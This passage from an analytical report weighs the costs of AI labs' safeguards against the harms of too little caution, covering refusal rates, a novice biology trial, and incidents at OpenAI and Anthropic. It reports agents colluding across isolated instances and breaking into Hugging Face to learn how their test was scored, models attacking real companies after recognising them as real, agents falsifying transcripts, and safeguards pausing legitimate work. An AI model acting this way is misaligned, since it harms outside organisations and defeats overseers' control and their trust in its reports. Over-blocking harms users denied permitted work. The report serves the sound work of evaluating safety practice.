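The evidence for Astra comes mostly from OpenAI's own description. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if the task was sent through OpenAI's API, it stops. The announcement did not estimate how often these interruptions would happen.

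Limiting advanced cyber work to a few testers may also weaken security, because defenders without access cannot use Astra to look for unknown flaws in their own software. Any harm grows if attackers soon get similar tools elsewhere, as OpenAI expects. Measuring it would require knowing how many flaws stayed open because defenders had to wait, and how many of those flaws attackers then exploited.

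The cost of a delay, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, is harder to estimate than its dates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Some of this delay was a precaution about Astra's capability, and some was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. A pause that follows an accident results from too little caution, so the same two weeks could count as a loss from either overestimating or underestimating capability.

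The costs of Anthropic's security drive are easier to separate from the costs of its incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began the drive in April, before it discovered its own incidents, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If each engineer spent two months on this work, it took 25 engineer-years. Anthropic's pauses in cyber evaluations and in higher-risk training environments came after the discovery in July, so they count as costs of the incidents.

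| Burden | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | About 1% | Anthropic's measurement |
| Refusals by the same classifiers on production traffic | 0.05% | Anthropic's measurement |
| Refusals of harmless sequences in a screening task | 0% to 38%, depending on the model | *BioFirewall*'s measurement |
| Extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring | About 20% | Constantin's report |
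| Engineers moved to security and related work at Anthropic | About 150 | Anthropic's statement |
| Delay to OpenAI's training | Dates only | OpenAI's statement |
| Interruptions to legitimate work on Astra | No rate in the announcement | OpenAI's statement |

For Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic likewise acknowledged false positives and "moderate compute overhead" without giving numbers in its announcement.

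### A laboratory trial of novices

The biological precautions of 2025 rested on the possibility that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models included Opus 4, and none had safety classifiers switched on, so the trial measured something close to the help that Anthropic's precaution was meant to prevent.

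Participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five people without access (6.6%) completed the core series of three tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

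Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have been slightly harmful, useless or very helpful, although the analysis puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. People with the models also got further, with a higher share of them reaching the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

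These results are evidence against the view that mid-2025 models greatly helped novices. The group with only the internet also roughly matches the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without the models and 27% with them. Forecasters had underestimated several benchmark scores, but here they overestimated how much models would help people do laboratory work.

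However, the trial does not show that the precautions were mistaken. With so few completions, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a developer gives a 10% probability to the models doubling those odds and otherwise expects no effect, a non-significant result from a trial with a 5% false alarm rate should lower that probability only to about 7%. If the developer instead gives the 10% to a tripling, it should fall to about 3%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence, because slightly fewer people succeeded with the models than without, but they don't rule out an effect that matters. In the invented payoff table, restricted release is the best choice at either 7% or 3%.

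The participants may also have gotten less help from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not have helped much. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

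The participants and models do not represent every case that concerns a developer. Someone with more training might recognise a model's errors and ask better questions, and Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns expert teams. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, and newer models may help more. Even if later trials confirmed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could have been right to protect it in May 2025, when the company did not have that evidence.

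### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest harm from too little caution came during testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

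Agents also gained full control of an OpenAI research computing cluster, which the company had to rebuild. OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the activity, along with models derived from it. Its customers lost no data or service. METR estimates that the independent inquiry alone used about $400,000 in computing credits. All of this is far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

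The incident is partly evidence that OpenAI underestimated capability. OpenAI said its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", and it now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone, sometimes because one agent risked failing its own task to gather information for the others. An evaluation that scores each agent separately would miss such an ability, even with excellent elicitation.

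Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. After an alert on June 27, staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run could continue. In early July they found a more serious breach of an internal system, made repairs, and restarted the evaluations two days later. A better estimate of the models' abilities would not have helped unless it had also changed how staff responded.

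The agents' conduct also contributed to the damage. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, and that agents joined in even after reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. An equally capable model that stopped when a task proved impossible would probably have done no damage.

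OpenAI had also switched off its customer safeguards so that the evaluation would measure the models' full ability. When it later recreated the conditions, its standard product setup cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures come from the company's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for.

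Developers test a model partly to avoid underestimating it, but the test itself can be unsafe if they have already underestimated it. To draw out the model's full capabilities, evaluators remove safeguards and push it hard, but they have to build the test environment before they know what the model can do. A developer that waits for the results before assuming high capability may already have run the most dangerous test in an environment too weak to contain the model.

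METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found such access in six, or about one in 23,500. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and gave a fuller account of the others.

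| Model | Consequence | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Access to third-party systems | Broke in after it could not abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Access to several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software ran on 15 systems, and the model reached a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
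| Internal research model | Access to one company's application after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic underestimated what its models could do. In the three cases it disclosed in July, the models used basic techniques. They didn't need an unknown flaw to reach the internet, because Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left a connection open while telling the models there was none. A developer with a perfect estimate of the models' hacking skill could have made the same mistake. Capability still affected the damage, since a weaker model might have accomplished little with the same connection.

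In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, after further investigation, it had decided that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements, and it described their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task and their behaviour as reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

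Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic most clearly underestimated the models' propensity to cause harm. A worst-case assumption about capability could still have helped indirectly by leading Anthropic to check the test environment more carefully or monitor it as closely as its other systems.

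Incidents like these can stay hidden for months. The fourth happened in January and came to light in August. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but similar incidents could remain undetected at developers that have not searched theirs.

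### A common scale

The two sets of harms come from different decisions. Classifier refusals and limited access result from restricting a release. The break-ins happened in tests with the usual safeguards off, so they provide little evidence of what would have happened if the same models had been released without restrictions. They are better evidence of the harm from testing and training a capable model in a weakly secured environment.

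The records also differ in quality. A developer can count refusals every day across a huge volume of traffic, but the harms that thresholds are meant to prevent are rare, and none of these incidents came close to one. The absence of such harms so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a developer released ten models without severe harm, the chance of severe harm per release could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

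A rough calculation shows how these costs might be compared in dollars. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a year and spends $1 billion on computing, each refusal costs a user $2, and a severe harm would cost $200 billion. At the 2025 classifiers' refusal and computing rates, the safeguards cost about $238 million a year, so they are worthwhile if they lower the annual chance of severe harm by at least 0.12 percentage points. At the January 2026 rates, they cost about $11 million, and a reduction of 0.0055 points is enough. Only the refusal and computing rates were measured. The calculation also leaves out the researchers and defenders for whom a refusal costs far more than $2.

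Better data could replace several of the invented numbers. Specialists could review a random sample of refusals to see how many were mistaken, and ask the users how much time they lost and whether they found help elsewhere. A developer could also randomly vary the strictness of its classifiers among vetted users and compare how much they accomplish at each level. For defenders, the useful measure would be how long serious flaws stay unfixed with and without access to the model.

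On the other side, developers and affected organisations could publish the staff time, repairs, lost service and other losses from each incident, along with the number of runs in which it could have happened. Anthropic's count of the runs it searched is a start. Near misses belong in the same record, but valuing them requires estimating how often they would lead to something much worse. That estimate is the hardest number to obtain and the one that most affects the comparison.

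Investigators would also need to know what the developer believed before the incident. If OpenAI had written down in June what it thought its agents could plausibly do together, and what level of containment that called for, investigators could have determined whether the company underestimated the agents' capabilities or estimated them correctly but failed to act on that estimate.
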